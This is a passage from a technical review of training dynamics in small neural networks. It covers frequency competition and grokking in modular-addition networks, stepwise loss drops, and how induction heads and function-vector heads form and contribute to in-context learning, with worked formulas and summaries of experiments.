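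Once the phases match, α² approaches 2β² as the frequency grows, so the second equation becomes dβ/dt = 2pβ². This has the same form as weight growth in the simplified parity network of Barak and colleagues. Small initial differences therefore become large. If one frequency starts 10% larger than another, by the time it has grown a hundredfold, the other has grown only tenfold. He and colleagues call this a lottery ticket mechanism because the random starting weights determine which frequency each neuron ends up with.

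Their proof about which frequency dominates covers only frequencies that start at the same size, in which case the one with the smallest mismatch is very likely to dominate. When the sizes differ, their experiments show that a larger initial size and a smaller mismatch both help, but no theorem establishes how much extra initial size makes up for a larger mismatch.

Because each neuron's frequency depends on its own random initialization, a wide network should end up with every frequency. Phases that start evenly spread should also stay that way, which He and colleagues prove in the limit of infinitely many neurons. The argument doesn't directly apply to transformers, where all the neurons read from a shared embedding and their frequencies may not be independent.

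### How the neurons vote

Besides the useful wave, a single neuron adds others that depend on its phase, and for many pairs it can give more weight to the wrong answer than the right one. He and colleagues describe the network as taking a majority vote, in which these errors cancel.

Suppose that each frequency has N neurons with evenly spread phases, and that α²β has the same value, a, for every neuron. Adding up the N squaring neurons at one frequency leaves

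aN × [½cos(w(x + y − c)) + ¼cos(w(2x − c)) + ¼cos(w(2y − c))]

The next step is to add up all the frequencies. The sum of a cosine over all (p − 1)/2 frequencies is (p − 1)/2 if the number multiplying w is zero modulo p, and −½ otherwise. The logit for c is therefore

(aN/2) × [−1 + (p/2)·1(c = x + y) + (p/4)·1(c = 2x) + (p/4)·1(c = 2y)]

where 1(…) is one if the equation in the brackets holds modulo p and zero if it doesn't. With p = 23, x = 3 and y = 9, the logits are:

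| Possible answer | Logit |
|---|---|
| 12, which is x + y | 5.25aN |
| 6, which is 2x | 2.375aN |
| 18, which is 2y | 2.375aN |
| The other 20 answers | −0.5aN |

The correct answer leads the two false peaks by 2.875aN, or aNp/8. If the weights are reasonably large, this lead gives the correct answer nearly all the probability, about 0.99998 when aN = 4. When x and y are equal, all three peaks coincide and the lead is four times as large.

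The false peaks are another form of the pizza algorithm's weakness, since each neuron's useful wave shrinks when x and y are nearly opposite each other on its circle. They arise because x and y share the same weights. In Gromov's construction, the two inputs have independent phases, so the waves that peak at 2x and 2y cancel along with the other unwanted waves.

He et al. tested how the spread of frequencies and phases affects the loss by building networks with 128 equally strong neurons. With all 11 frequencies, the loss was 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁵. It rose to 0.029 on average with four frequencies and to 1.64 with one. Limiting the phases to a fifth of the circle raised it to 4.82, which is worse than guessing. A network can answer correctly with far fewer frequencies, since the number it needs grows only logarithmically with the modulus. But for a fixed number of neurons, it is most confident when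 it uses every frequency.

### Swapping the activation function

These formulas are for squaring neurons, while the trained network used ReLU. He and colleagues tested whether the difference matters by replacing ReLU in the finished network with other functions, without any retraining:

| Function used at test time | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU (original) | 100% | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Absolute value | 100% | 0.000 |
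| Square | 100% | 0.000 |
| Fourth power | 100% | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Eighth power | 100% | 0.051 |
| Exponential | 100% | 6.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Unchanged input | 4.1% | 4.246 |
| Cube | 3.6% | 3.891 |

The functions that fail are odd, meaning that reversing the sign of the input reverses the sign of the output. If the phases are evenly spread, each neuron has a partner whose input phase is half a turn away. The partner receives the opposite input but has the same output weights, because the output phase is twice the input phase and so differs by a full turn. With an odd function, the two neurons' contributions therefore cancel. ReLU(z) is half of z plus half of |z|, so the half of z cancels and the network in effect uses absolute values.

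This would also explain why the loss fell when Wu and colleagues replaced ReLU with the absolute value in networks that add modulo 53. The change removes the x/2 half of ReLU, which contributes only noise, and doubles the |x|/2 half, which does the useful computation.

The test is good evidence that squaring neurons are a reasonable model of the trained network. It doesn't show that ReLU and squaring neurons learn the same way, and in practice they differ. He et al. found that training with squaring neurons is often unstable, because a few neurons with well-matched initial phases grow much faster than the others and dominate the output. This affects ReLU neurons less.

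With ReLU, neurons that start with a single frequency also pick up small amounts of others. In one experiment, a neuron that started at frequency 1 developed small components at 3 and 5 in its input weights and at 2 and 3 in its output weights. He et al. prove that for large p, the size of these extra components falls roughly with the square of their multiple of the starting frequency, so the starting frequency remains dominant.

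### Grokking in three stages

To produce grokking, He and colleagues trained the ReLU network on a random 75% of the pairs with a weight decay of 2.0. They divide training into three stages.

In the first, which lasted about 2,200 steps, the network memorised its training examples. Test accuracy also reached about 70%, but the network answered correctly only on pairs whose reversed version was in the training set. It adds the weights for x and y, so it cannot give 3 + 9 and 9 + 3 different answers.

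The network memorised the training examples in two stages. By step 1,000 it had memorised the pairs that appear in the training set in both orders, which count twice in the loss. Over the same period, its accuracy on training pairs that appear in only one order fell to zero, so it lost even the few it had initially got right by chance. It memorised these rarer pairs only afterwards. Training on some examples can thus temporarily reduce accuracy on others in the same training set.

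By the end of memorisation, each neuron already had a leading frequency, mixed with smaller amounts of others. During the second stage, the gradient of the loss kept enlarging the weights while weight decay removed the weaker frequencies, and test loss dropped sharply. Around step 10,000, the loss was so low that its gradient had little effect. Weight decay then dominated the third stage, shrinking the weights as test accuracy slowly approached 100%.

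The second stage differs from what Nanda and colleagues saw in their transformer, where the sum of squared weights fell as the network generalised. Here the overall size of the weights was still rising when test loss fell. In both cases, the weights became concentrated on fewer frequencies, which suggests that this concentration matters more than total size.

The three stages are an interpretation of measurements, and the proofs about competing frequencies do not establish them. Those proofs assume that the network trains on every pair, which leaves no unseen pairs to generalise to. The case is also mild, since test accuracy had already reached 70% before the network generalised.

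### Why the loss can fall in steps

A network may learn in sudden steps even without memorisation. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) explains this for networks with one hidden layer and very small starting weights by dividing the neurons into dormant and active.

At first all the neurons are dormant, meaning too small to affect the output noticeably. Each one turns towards the direction in which its output would best match the remaining error, and grows at a rate that depends on how good the match is. For squaring neurons, the growth rate is also proportional to the square of the neuron's size, so growth is extremely slow at the start. A neuron's direction changes much faster than its size, so it usually points in a useful direction well before it is large enough to affect the output noticeably.

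When the first neuron grows large enough, it becomes active and the loss drops. The active neurons then adjust together until they can lower the loss no further. This changes the remaining error, so the dormant neurons turn towards the part of the target the network has not yet fitted, and the next plateau begins.

Kunin and colleagues apply this to a version of modular addition in which each number is a pattern of p values. The pattern for 1 is the pattern for 0 shifted one place around a circle, the pattern for 2 is shifted two places, and so on. The network receives the patterns for x and y and must output the pattern for x + y. A Fourier transform splits the pattern into waves of different sizes, and the network learns the largest wave first. With squared error, the loss after learning some of the waves is

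(sum of the squared sizes of the waves not yet learned) / p

In their example, p is 20 and the pattern consists of three waves with sizes 10, 5 and 2.5. The formula gives a loss of 6.56 at the start, then 1.56, 0.31 and zero. Six neurons are enough to fit one wave exactly, and the network had 18. It learned the three waves in the expected order, close to the times in a simulation of the theory. The minimum waiting time is inversely proportional to the cube of the wave's size, so for dormant neurons of the same size, a wave half as large takes at least eight times as long.

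This gives no fixed order for ordinary modular addition, because each number is a separate symbol. Such a symbol corresponds to a pattern with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, in which all the waves have the same size. The random starting weights must then determine the order, as in the account of He and colleagues.

Kunin and colleagues' proof that their procedure matches gradient descent covers only a much simpler linear model, in the limit of vanishingly small starting weights and step sizes. They also note that real loss curves are often smooth. This might be because the theory does not apply to those networks, or because many small drops in the loss overlap.

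### Which layer learns first

*Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) combines memorisation and feature learning in one mathematical framework, also with three stages. The first is the lazy regime that Kumar and colleagues describe, in which the output layer fits the training examples using random hidden features. In the second stage, each hidden neuron independently learns a feature from the gradient that the output layer passes back, which already contains information about the correct answers. The neuron in effect climbs an energy function whose peaks are the possible features. In the third stage, the neurons begin to affect one another, and the gradient shifts to direct them towards features that are still missing, much as the remaining error directs dormant neurons.

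Tian describes memorisation followed by two stages of generalisation, as do He and colleagues, but they disagree about what the network has learned when it finishes memorising. In Tian's account the hidden features are still random during memorisation, whereas He and colleagues found that neurons already had a leading frequency by the end of it. Gromov saw no periodic structure in the weights at that point, which fits Tian's description better. The experiments differed in their loss functions, starting weights and use of weight decay, so both descriptions may be right for their own conditions.

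Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Neural Collapse*, also argue that the output layer develops its structure first, but they propose a different mechanism. In their account, the output weights arrange the answers on a circle. The gradient that reaches the embeddings then lies in the plane of this circle, and weight decay removes the parts of the embeddings outside that plane, so the embeddings form a circle too. General theories of classification suggest that 97 answers should spread over 96 dimensions to be as far apart as possible. Tan and colleagues calculate that this would lower the cross-entropy only slightly compared with a circle and would require much larger weights.

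The argument assumes that the output weights end up in a single plane, with one frequency, but most networks in this field use several frequencies or all of them. A single circle also gives the correct answer only a tiny margin, so the network needs very large weights to assign that answer a high probability. The claim that the output layer organises first could still hold for networks with several circles, but the proof does not cover them.

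### Exact formulas for the loss

None of these theories gives an exact formula for the loss throughout training on ordinary modular addition. Yarotsky, Golikov and Gusev (2026), in *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions*, show how difficult finding one would be. They expand the loss as a power series in training time and use diagrams to track the terms, as physicists do for particle interactions. For large models, the series sometimes adds up to an explicit formula.

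Yarotsky and colleagues' target is an identity tensor, a grid of numbers with ones along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The two-dimensional version is the identity matrix, and the three-dimensional version is closely related to modular addition. They solve the problem completely only for the matrix, with a symmetric model. In four dimensions, their formula works only when training runs in reverse and increases the loss.

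## How induction heads form in controlled tasks

The parts of an induction circuit depend on one another, whereas neurons in a one-hidden-layer network can at first learn largely independently. An induction head has nothing to match until a previous-token head has recorded which token came before each position, and that record lowers the loss only once a later head reads it. Researchers study how such a circuit starts to form by training small transformers on artificial sequences, which lets them control the data exactly and alter parts of the network during training.

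### Why parts that are useless alone produce a jump

*What needs to go right for an induction head?*, by Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, explains the jump with a model of three vectors that must be multiplied together. Three single numbers, a, b and c, are enough to show the effect. Suppose their product should equal 1:

loss = ½(1 − abc)²

Gradient descent changes a at the rate bc(1 − abc), and changes b and c in the same way. As in the simplified parity network of Barak and colleagues, each number grows slowly while the others are small. If all three start at 0.1, they take 8.1 units of time to reach 0.5, while the loss falls only from 0.50 to 0.38. In another 1.4 units they reach 0.9 and the loss drops to 0.04.

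With b and c fixed at 1 from the start, a grows at the rate 1 − a, and the loss falls to 0.04 after 1.2 units of time without a plateau. A smooth loss curve therefore suggests that only one part is still learning, while a plateau followed by a jump suggests several parts that depend on each other. Singh and colleagues used this difference to study the parts of the induction circuit separately.

### Clamping parts of the circuit

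Their network had two attention layers with eight heads each and no MLPs. Each sequence contained two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the images again. For the sequence A 0 B 1 A, the right answer is 0. The researchers drew new labels from a set of five for every sequence, so the network could not memorise which label belonged to which image. It soon learned to guess between the two labels in the sequence, which gave 50% accuracy. Accuracy stayed at that level for a long time, then jumped to almost 100%.

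Clamping means holding some of the network's activations at ideal values throughout training. The method has four steps:

1. Keep one head in the second layer and switch off the others, so that no other head can take over.
2. Choose a part of the circuit and work out what it would produce for each sequence if it worked perfectly.
3. Train a new network from scratch, overwriting that part's activations with the ideal ones at every step. Only the other parts have to learn.
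4. Examine the loss curve. If it still has a plateau and a jump, clamp more parts and repeat.

For the sequence A 0 B 1 A, for example, the researchers clamped the matching step by making the induction head put all its attention on the 0. To clamp the first layer, they had the second layer compute its attention from A A 0 B A, the sequence a perfect previous-token head would supply, and copy from the original sequence.

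| Clamped from the start | Loss curve |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Plateau, then a jump lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention of one previous-token head | Nearly the same |
| The whole first layer | Sharper jump, about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying to the output | Short plateau, then a jump of about 50,000 iterations |
| The first layer and copying | Close to a smooth decline |
| The first layer and matching | Smooth decline |

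Singh and colleagues conclude that three parts have to be in place: the previous-token step, the matching of the current token to an earlier one, and the copying of the attended label to the output. Copying can also cause the delay, although earlier explanations mostly treated it as easy. Increasing the number of labels slowed copying but not matching, while increasing the number of image classes had the reverse effect. Either change delayed the jump in the full network.

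Researchers clamped activations because clamping weights gave misleading results. The second layer has to learn where in the residual stream the first layer writes, and that location depends on the random starting weights. When the researchers froze a trained first layer, the rest of the network learned much faster if both parts came from the same random initialization.

Progress measures alone would not have revealed all of this. If researchers take checkpoints from ordinary training and make everything except copying perfect in each one, copying also seems to appear in a jump. The clamped runs show that copying has no hidden parts of its own, so its jump in ordinary training must come from its dependence on the rest of the circuit. But in a clamped run, one part learns while the others already work perfectly, which never happens in ordinary training. Researchers can therefore use clamped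 runs to identify parts that depend on each other, but not to determine the order in which they form.

The full network also learned more induction heads than it needed. All eight heads in the second layer behaved like induction heads to some degree. The strongest reached 98% accuracy alone, and the other seven together reached the same accuracy without it. Any one of the eight could learn the task when the researchers switched off the rest throughout training, but the jump came later than in the full network. The extra heads seem to speed up learning, even though the trained network can work without them.

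### Learning from the context or from the weights

Reddy (2024), in *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning*, used a task with two possible solutions. Each sequence had eight labelled items followed by a target item, and normally at least one of the eight belonged to the target's class. Because each class kept the same label throughout training, a network could either memorise every class's label or find the matching item in the sequence and copy its label. Copying is a form of in-context learning, in which a network uses information in the prompt to predict better without changing its weights. Reddy measured in-context learning with classes the network had never seen, and memorisation with sequences unlikely to contain the target's class.

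More classes, more variation within each class, and several items of the target's class in the same sequence all favoured in-context learning. The first two make memorising harder, and the third gives the network more examples to copy from. Networks usually learned one strategy, memorising or using the context, at the expense of the other. They learned both when a class's frequency was inversely proportional to its frequency rank, roughly as with words in natural language. They then memorised the common classes and used the context for rare ones.

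Reddy suggests that the two solutions develop independently at different speeds, until one brings the loss close to zero and leaves little training signal for the other. The networks can settle on the in-context solution only if it works on all the training data. When some sequences were not guaranteed to contain the target's class, the networks always ended up memorising.

### Three nested steps

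The in-context solution appeared in two stages. The network first learned to guess among the eight labels in the sequence instead of all 32, which slowly raised its accuracy from 1/32 towards 1/8. Then both attention layers abruptly formed an induction circuit.

Reddy reproduced this with a model that has one adjustable number for each layer. Let p be the share of attention that a label gives to the item before it, m the strength of matching in the second layer, and N the number of pairs. The target's attention to the right label is then

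e^(mp) / (e^(mp) + 2N)

With N = 8 and m = 5, this is 90% if the previous-token head works perfectly (p = 1). In an untrained first layer, p is 1/9, and the same matching strength gives 10%, not much more than the 6% that uniform attention would give.

A third number, s, is the strength with which the final classifier turns the retrieved label into a logit. The right label's lead in the logits is

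over other labels in the sequence: s(e^(mp) − 1) / (e^(mp) + 2N)

over labels not in the sequence: s·e^(mp) / (e^(mp) + 2N)

Before any matching, m is zero, so the first lead is zero for any s. The second lead is s/17, which is small but enough for s to grow slowly. Once s is large, improvements in m and p affect the loss much more, and both rise quickly.

If this is right, the early guessing stage matters for later learning. Reddy tested this by using only eight labels and putting all of them in every sequence, so that guessing among the labels present gave no advantage. Only two of six runs learned the in-context solution, and the other four settled on a worse one.

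### From single symbols to pairs

Another easy solution seems to hinder the formation of induction heads. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers on Markov chains, sequences where each symbol's probability depends only on the previous symbol. Every sequence came from a new chain with random probabilities, usually over two or three symbols, so the network had to estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself.

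The network's predictions followed three rules in turn. For the sequence A B A B C A B A, they give these probabilities for the next symbol:

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform: ignore the sequence | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Single symbols: count how often each has appeared | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| Pairs: count what has followed A | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.17 |

The rule for pairs estimates the probability that symbol j follows symbol i as

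(c_ij + 1) / (N_i + k)

where c_ij is the number of times j has followed i, N_i is the number of times any symbol has followed i, and k is the number of symbols. In the example, B has followed A all three times, which gives (3 + 1)/(3 + 3), or 0.67. The extra 1 keeps the estimate cautious when there are few examples.

To apply this rule, the network forms what Edelman and colleagues call a statistical induction head. This head attends to every token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current symbol, so its output reflects how often each symbol came next. During training, the loss fell quickly to the level of the single-symbol rule, stayed near it for a long time and then dropped close to the best possible value. When each symbol depended on the previous two, training went through four stages, with a longer rule at each stage.

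Edelman and colleagues tested whether the single-symbol rule helps or hinders learning of the pair rule by training networks on chains in which single-symbol frequencies carry no useful information. These networks learned the pair rule much faster, even when tested on the original kind of chain. The researchers first wrote that the simpler solution "may delay" the better one, then dropped the "may" in a later abstract of *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*.

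The change of data could have sped up learning in other ways, but a simplified version of the network suggests a reason for the delay. In the first training step, the second layer begins to match identical symbols, while the first layer attends mainly to the current token. The first layer starts to favour the previous token only in the next step. If the second layer is still close to uniform, a first layer that attends to the current token computes exactly the single-symbol counts. The same analysis predicts a useless side effect, a temporary preference for tokens three, five and more places back. Edelman and colleagues also found this preference in ordinary transformers, which makes the explanation more credible.

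Reddy's networks often failed when they couldn't start by guessing among the labels in the sequence, while the networks that could start by counting single symbols learned faster without that option. The difference probably lies in what each partial solution trains. Guessing among the labels strengthens the classifier, which the induction circuit also needs. Counting single symbols pulls the first layer towards the wrong token, and the network has to unlearn this later.

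### Nineteen numbers, three of which matter

Reddy chose the three numbers in the model by hand. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, derived a similar reduction from gradient descent. Their transformer has two attention layers and appends each layer's output to the stream instead of adding it. Items, labels and positions are random vectors of length D. The network has 28D² weights, but if they all start at zero and each step uses the average gradient over all possible data, 19 numbers describe all the weights throughout training.

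The proof relies on symmetry. Rotating all the item vectors in the same way leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, so the average gradient must also stay the same. A matrix that no rotation changes can only be a multiple of the identity matrix. Muşat and colleagues apply such arguments to each block of weights and show that every block is either zero or fixed by one or two numbers. The first layer has three of these numbers, the second has twelve and the output layer has four.

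Only three of the 19 grew large in the experiments, one in each layer, and together they form an induction circuit. When the researchers trained only these three, the loss fell in almost the same way and slightly earlier, so the circuit can start forming without the other 16.

With only the three numbers trainable, Muşat and colleagues proved that they always emerge in the same order, from the output layer back to the first layer:

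- **Output.** Untrained attention averages the whole context, which includes the right label. The signal is proportional to 1/N for N pairs, so the output number emerges in a time proportional to N.
- **Matching.** The untrained first layer puts a faint trace of each item into the label after it. This weakens the signal by another factor of N, and the matching number takes a time proportional to N².
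- **Previous token.** By now the other two parts work, so the first layer gets a strong signal and catches up quickly. The total time is still proportional to N².

For long contexts, doubling the number of pairs should therefore make the wait about four times as long. The proof assumes that all the input vectors are perpendicular and that the query always matches the last pair. It also explains how the circuit can start to form even though two of its three parts are useless alone. The output number lowers the loss slightly by itself. Better matching helps only after the output number has grown, and the previous-token number affects the answer only after matching has begun.

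The order may be specific to such tasks. In Howe's forecasting experiments, the previous-token head formed well before the network could continue repeated sequences. Muşat and colleagues score only the answer to the final query, so attending to the previous token has no other use in their task that could make the previous-token head form early.

### Repetition and sparse attention

A plateau can also occur with a single attention layer, as Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) showed in *The emergence of sparse attention*. Their simplest network receives T random vectors of length d and must apply a fixed transformation to the last one. Attention starts out uniform, so the last vector gets only 1/T of the weight. Because this signal is weak, the network learns the transformation slowly at first. Attention then begins to focus on the last vector, which strengthens the signal and speeds up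 learning of both the transformation and the attention pattern. The plateau's length is proportional to T√d, up to a logarithmic factor.

Repeating the relevant vector within a sequence shortens the plateau. If the vector appears B times, it gets B times as much attention at the start, and the plateau is about B times shorter. Using one particular vector in many training sequences also helps. The network soon learns how to transform that vector, which makes focused attention useful, and it then learns the rest faster.

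Zucchet and colleagues found similar effects on a recall task that requires an induction head. The length of the plateau grew as the number of pairs to the power 2.25, so doubling the pairs made it about 4.8 times as long, fairly close to the factor of four that Muşat and colleagues derive. Repetition within a sequence made learning up to four times as fast, and repetition across sequences up to twice as fast. Too much repetition taught the network shortcuts, such as choosing the most frequent value in the sequence, which fail on data without repetition.

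The repetition also has to be reliable. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) generated text from the word-pair statistics of English and controlled two quantities. Frequency is the share of tokens that have appeared earlier in the sequence, and reliability is how often such a token is followed by the same token as before. Induction heads formed at 10% frequency if reliability was at least 30%, but they never formed at 10% reliability, even with 90% frequency. The total amount of repetition is therefore not what matters most, since 10% frequency with 90% reliability produces as many repeated pairs as the reverse.

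In a further experiment with fully artificial languages, no induction heads formed, by the usual attention measure, when the next token did not depend on the current one, even with frequency and reliability both at 90%. At a frequency of 10% and a reliability of 30%, they formed with only one of the nine languages, which combined dependence between neighbouring tokens, groups of tokens that behave alike, and word frequencies like those of natural language.

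Aoyama and colleagues also found that in ordinary text, induction heads formed after fewer training steps when contexts were longer, the opposite of the result on the recall task. Longer contexts contain more repeated pairs and give the network more tokens per step, which seems to outweigh the greater difficulty of finding the right pair.

### A jump in the amount of data

Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, studied the previous-token step by itself. Their one-layer network must output the previous token at every position. They used Bayesian statistics to calculate which attention pattern is most probable for a given number of training sequences, rather than following the network through training. The calculation balances how well a pattern fits the data against a preference for small weights.

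The calculation reduces to how evenly the head spreads its attention and how strongly it focuses on the previous token. With ordinary softmax attention, the even and focused patterns are two separate optima. More data makes the focused pattern better, and in the main example the most probable pattern switched abruptly from even to focused at about 300 sequences. This switch is a phase transition of the same type as boiling. With linear attention, which omits the softmax, the network first learns to attend evenly and then shifts gradually to the previous token. Networks trained in the usual way closely matched both predictions.

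Lavie and colleagues infer that copying in softmax networks appears without any warning in observable quantities, which seems too broad to me. The jump they describe is between networks trained on different amounts of data, so warning signs could still appear within a single training run, such as those Howe used to forecast induction.

### When in-context learning fades

Singh and colleagues found in 2023 that in-context learning can emerge in a network and then disappear if training continues for long enough. That work led to the clamping experiments. Reddy did not see this loss in the two-layer networks. The 2023 networks had twelve layers and a finite training set, and Reddy suggests that larger networks may slowly memorise their training data and rely less on the context.

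Fading of this kind requires a task that the network can also solve from memory, so it could not happen in the clamping experiments, where the labels changed with every sequence. Fading is roughly the reverse of grokking, since the general method comes first and memorisation replaces it. It also differs from ungrokking, which Varma and colleagues produced by removing training examples, because here the data stays the same. Reddy's idea of a race explains why a network might keep whichever solution it learns first, but not why a large network would stop using one that already works.

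## Induction heads in language models

Induction heads also form in models trained on ordinary text, even though predicting such text takes many skills besides continuing repeated sequences. Olsson and colleagues proposed in 2022 that these heads carry out most of the in-context learning in transformers of every size, but they described their evidence as preliminary and indirect.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" studied 34 transformers, each trained once, and measured the effect of removing a single attention head in more than 50,000 tests. Most of the models had one to six layers, with or without MLPs. Six others ranged from 13 million to 13 billion parameters.

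### A sudden gain from context

To measure in-context learning without choosing particular tasks, Olsson and colleagues compared how well a model predicts early and late tokens, averaged over many texts:

in-context learning score = loss at the 500th token − loss at the 50th token

A model that uses earlier text well has a lower loss at the 500th token than at the 50th, so the score is negative and a larger gap is better. A gap of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th.

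In models with at least two layers, the gap grew from under 0.15 to about 0.4 in a short window early in training, then stayed there. The window came after a few billion training tokens, perhaps 1–2% of the way through training for the large models. Induction heads formed in the same window. Olsson and colleagues call this the phase change.

The phase change also appears as a bump in the training loss curve. The loss normally falls more and more slowly, but here it briefly fell faster again. The loss is an average over all kinds of tokens, so improvement at a rare skill such as arithmetic would hardly affect it. A visible bump therefore means the model's predictions changed on a large share of ordinary text.

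Olsson and colleagues looked at which predictions changed in the first paragraph of a Harry Potter book. The model got much better at completing the name "Dursleys", which occurs several times. It got worse at the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. An induction head would cause both changes.

### Six arguments

The coincidence in time is the first of six arguments for the hypothesis. It applies to models of all sizes, but it is only a correlation. At this point the model might be learning to combine heads in different layers, which could produce both induction heads and other mechanisms that improve the score. Also, the large models had only about 15 checkpoints each, so changes that seem simultaneous might not be.

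The second argument uses the modified architecture, which blends each token's key with the previous token's key. One-layer models with this change went through the phase change, and two-layer models went through it earlier than usual. The gain from context appeared when the induction heads formed, as the hypothesis predicts. Olsson and colleagues tested this only in models with one and two layers, so it shows little about large models.

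The third and strongest argument comes from ablation. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. Ablations are harder to interpret in small models with MLPs, where attention and MLP layers may produce in-context learning together. Olsson and colleagues did not run ablations on their six larger models.

The fourth argument is a set of examples from the 13-billion-parameter model, where some heads that pass the random-token test for induction also do more abstract work. One of them helps with translation. As the model writes a sentence in French or German, the head attends to the English word that should be translated next, even when the word order differs. Another head works on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal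 or a fruit. At the colon, it gives about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the same type. These examples show that induction heads can do abstract work, but not how much of in-context learning the heads explain.

The fifth argument is that the mechanism should produce in-context learning. An induction head finds a similar earlier case and predicts the same outcome, so its predictions should improve as the text provides more cases. If the head compared meanings instead of exact tokens, the same mechanism could handle the abstract examples. Olsson and colleagues could not reverse-engineer the abstract heads to check this.

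The sixth argument is continuity. The measurements look much the same in small and large models, so the simplest assumption is that they have the same cause. But large models have many more heads, and during the phase change they might form other useful combinations that small models have too few heads for.

Olsson and colleagues grade the combined evidence as follows:

| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
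|---|---|---|---|
| They do some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They do most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

Olsson and colleagues rate the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models as "medium". That seems generous, because their in-context learning score hardly differs between a two-layer model and the 13-billion-parameter model, although large models are much better at picking up a new task from a prompt. They found that large models gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, and the score only compares positions after that, so it misses much of what makes large models better at using context.

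Later researchers have removed induction heads from larger models and tested the effect, mostly on tasks close to copying. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing all the induction heads reduced 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter models to chance on artificial sequences. A 3-billion-parameter model also got much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that removing the single strongest induction head from small open models impaired copying, but removing the MLP in the same layer impaired it as much or more.

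### Predicting when the heads form

The time at which induction heads form depends on how the training data is divided into steps. Aoyama and colleagues trained models with 50 million to 350 million parameters on web text, varying the number of sequences in each step (the batch size, B) and the number of tokens in each sequence (the context length, C). They added six Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and fitted a formula to the resulting 35 models:

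N = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

N is the number of tokens the model has been trained on when the heads start to form. With a context length of 1,024, the first and last factors multiply to about 8.0 million. For a batch size of 16, the remaining factor is 5.7, which gives about 46 million tokens. For a batch size of 512, it is 51, which gives about 410 million. In three runs of each setting, the heads formed after an average of about 53 million and 430 million tokens, respectively.

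Dividing these predictions by the number of tokens per step gives about 2,800 steps for the small batch and 780 for the large one. The large batch has 32 times as much text per step, but it reduces the number of steps before the heads form by a factor of only about 3.6. A model trained with larger batches therefore needs fewer steps but more text to form them.

The predicted and observed numbers of tokens have a correlation of 0.986. This makes the formula look somewhat better than it is, because the number of tokens is the number of steps multiplied by B and C, which are known in advance. Predicting the number of steps for models left out of the fit is a harder test. The formula explained between 77% and 93% of the variance in that test, which is still good for a rule with three fitted parameters.

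Model size made no detectable difference, though a model ten times as large could plausibly need anywhere from about a quarter fewer training steps to a third more. Baherwani and colleagues found that larger models learned to continue repeated sequences earlier on average, but their smallest model had 14 million parameters, so size may matter mainly for very small models.

The formula may not apply to every training setup. Olsson and colleagues trained their small models on sequences of 8,192 tokens, with about 128 sequences per step. For that setup, the formula predicts that induction heads form after about 370 million tokens, but the models went through the phase change at 1 to 3 billion. Their contexts were longer than any used to fit the formula, and their learning rate rose over the first 1.5 billion tokens, which could have delayed the heads.

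Repeated word pairs have more effect on how strong the heads become than on when they form. Aoyama and colleagues divided natural text into chunks of 64 tokens and varied the share of chunks with a repeated pair. A larger share did not significantly change when the heads started to develop, but it made them develop faster after that and end up stronger. When only 30% of chunks had a repeated pair, no induction heads formed. They also did not form with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, which rarely contain a repeated pair.

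In text generated from word-pair statistics, Aoyama and colleagues could also estimate how much repetition is enough. For the best head to give half its attention to the right token, the data needs roughly

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

If one token in ten has appeared before, a repeated token must be followed by the same token as last time in about 37% of cases for induction heads to form. If half the tokens have appeared before, about 20% is enough.

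### Function-vector heads

Most researchers use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, in which a model applies a task to a new case after seeing a few worked examples in the prompt. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested whether induction heads are also responsible for this. The rival explanation is function vectors, which Todd and colleagues described in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2024). A small number of attention heads pass on a function vector, which is a compact representation of a task. For example, adding the vector for antonyms can make a model produce antonyms without any examples in the prompt.

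Yin and Steinhardt identified function-vector heads in three steps:

1. Average a head's output over many prompts with examples of the same task.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrates the task.
3. Replace the head's output on the shuffled prompt with the average, and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.

A study compared function-vector heads with induction heads in twelve models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven of the models, the top 2% of heads by function-vector score had no overlap with the top 2% by induction score, and in the other five the overlap was 5–15%. But the two scores are correlated. Function-vector heads typically had higher induction scores than 90–95% of all heads.

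This correlation can make ablation results misleading, because removing the top induction heads may also remove some function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt therefore removed induction heads while keeping the top 2% of function-vector heads, and did the reverse. They measured accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten worked examples in each prompt.

In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads while sparing function-vector heads hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads hurt it a lot, and the difference grew with model size. In the smallest model, removing either kind of head had a similar effect. When function-vector heads were not spared, removing induction heads did more damage than removing random ones, which may explain why earlier ablations seemed to show that induction heads were important for few-shot learning.

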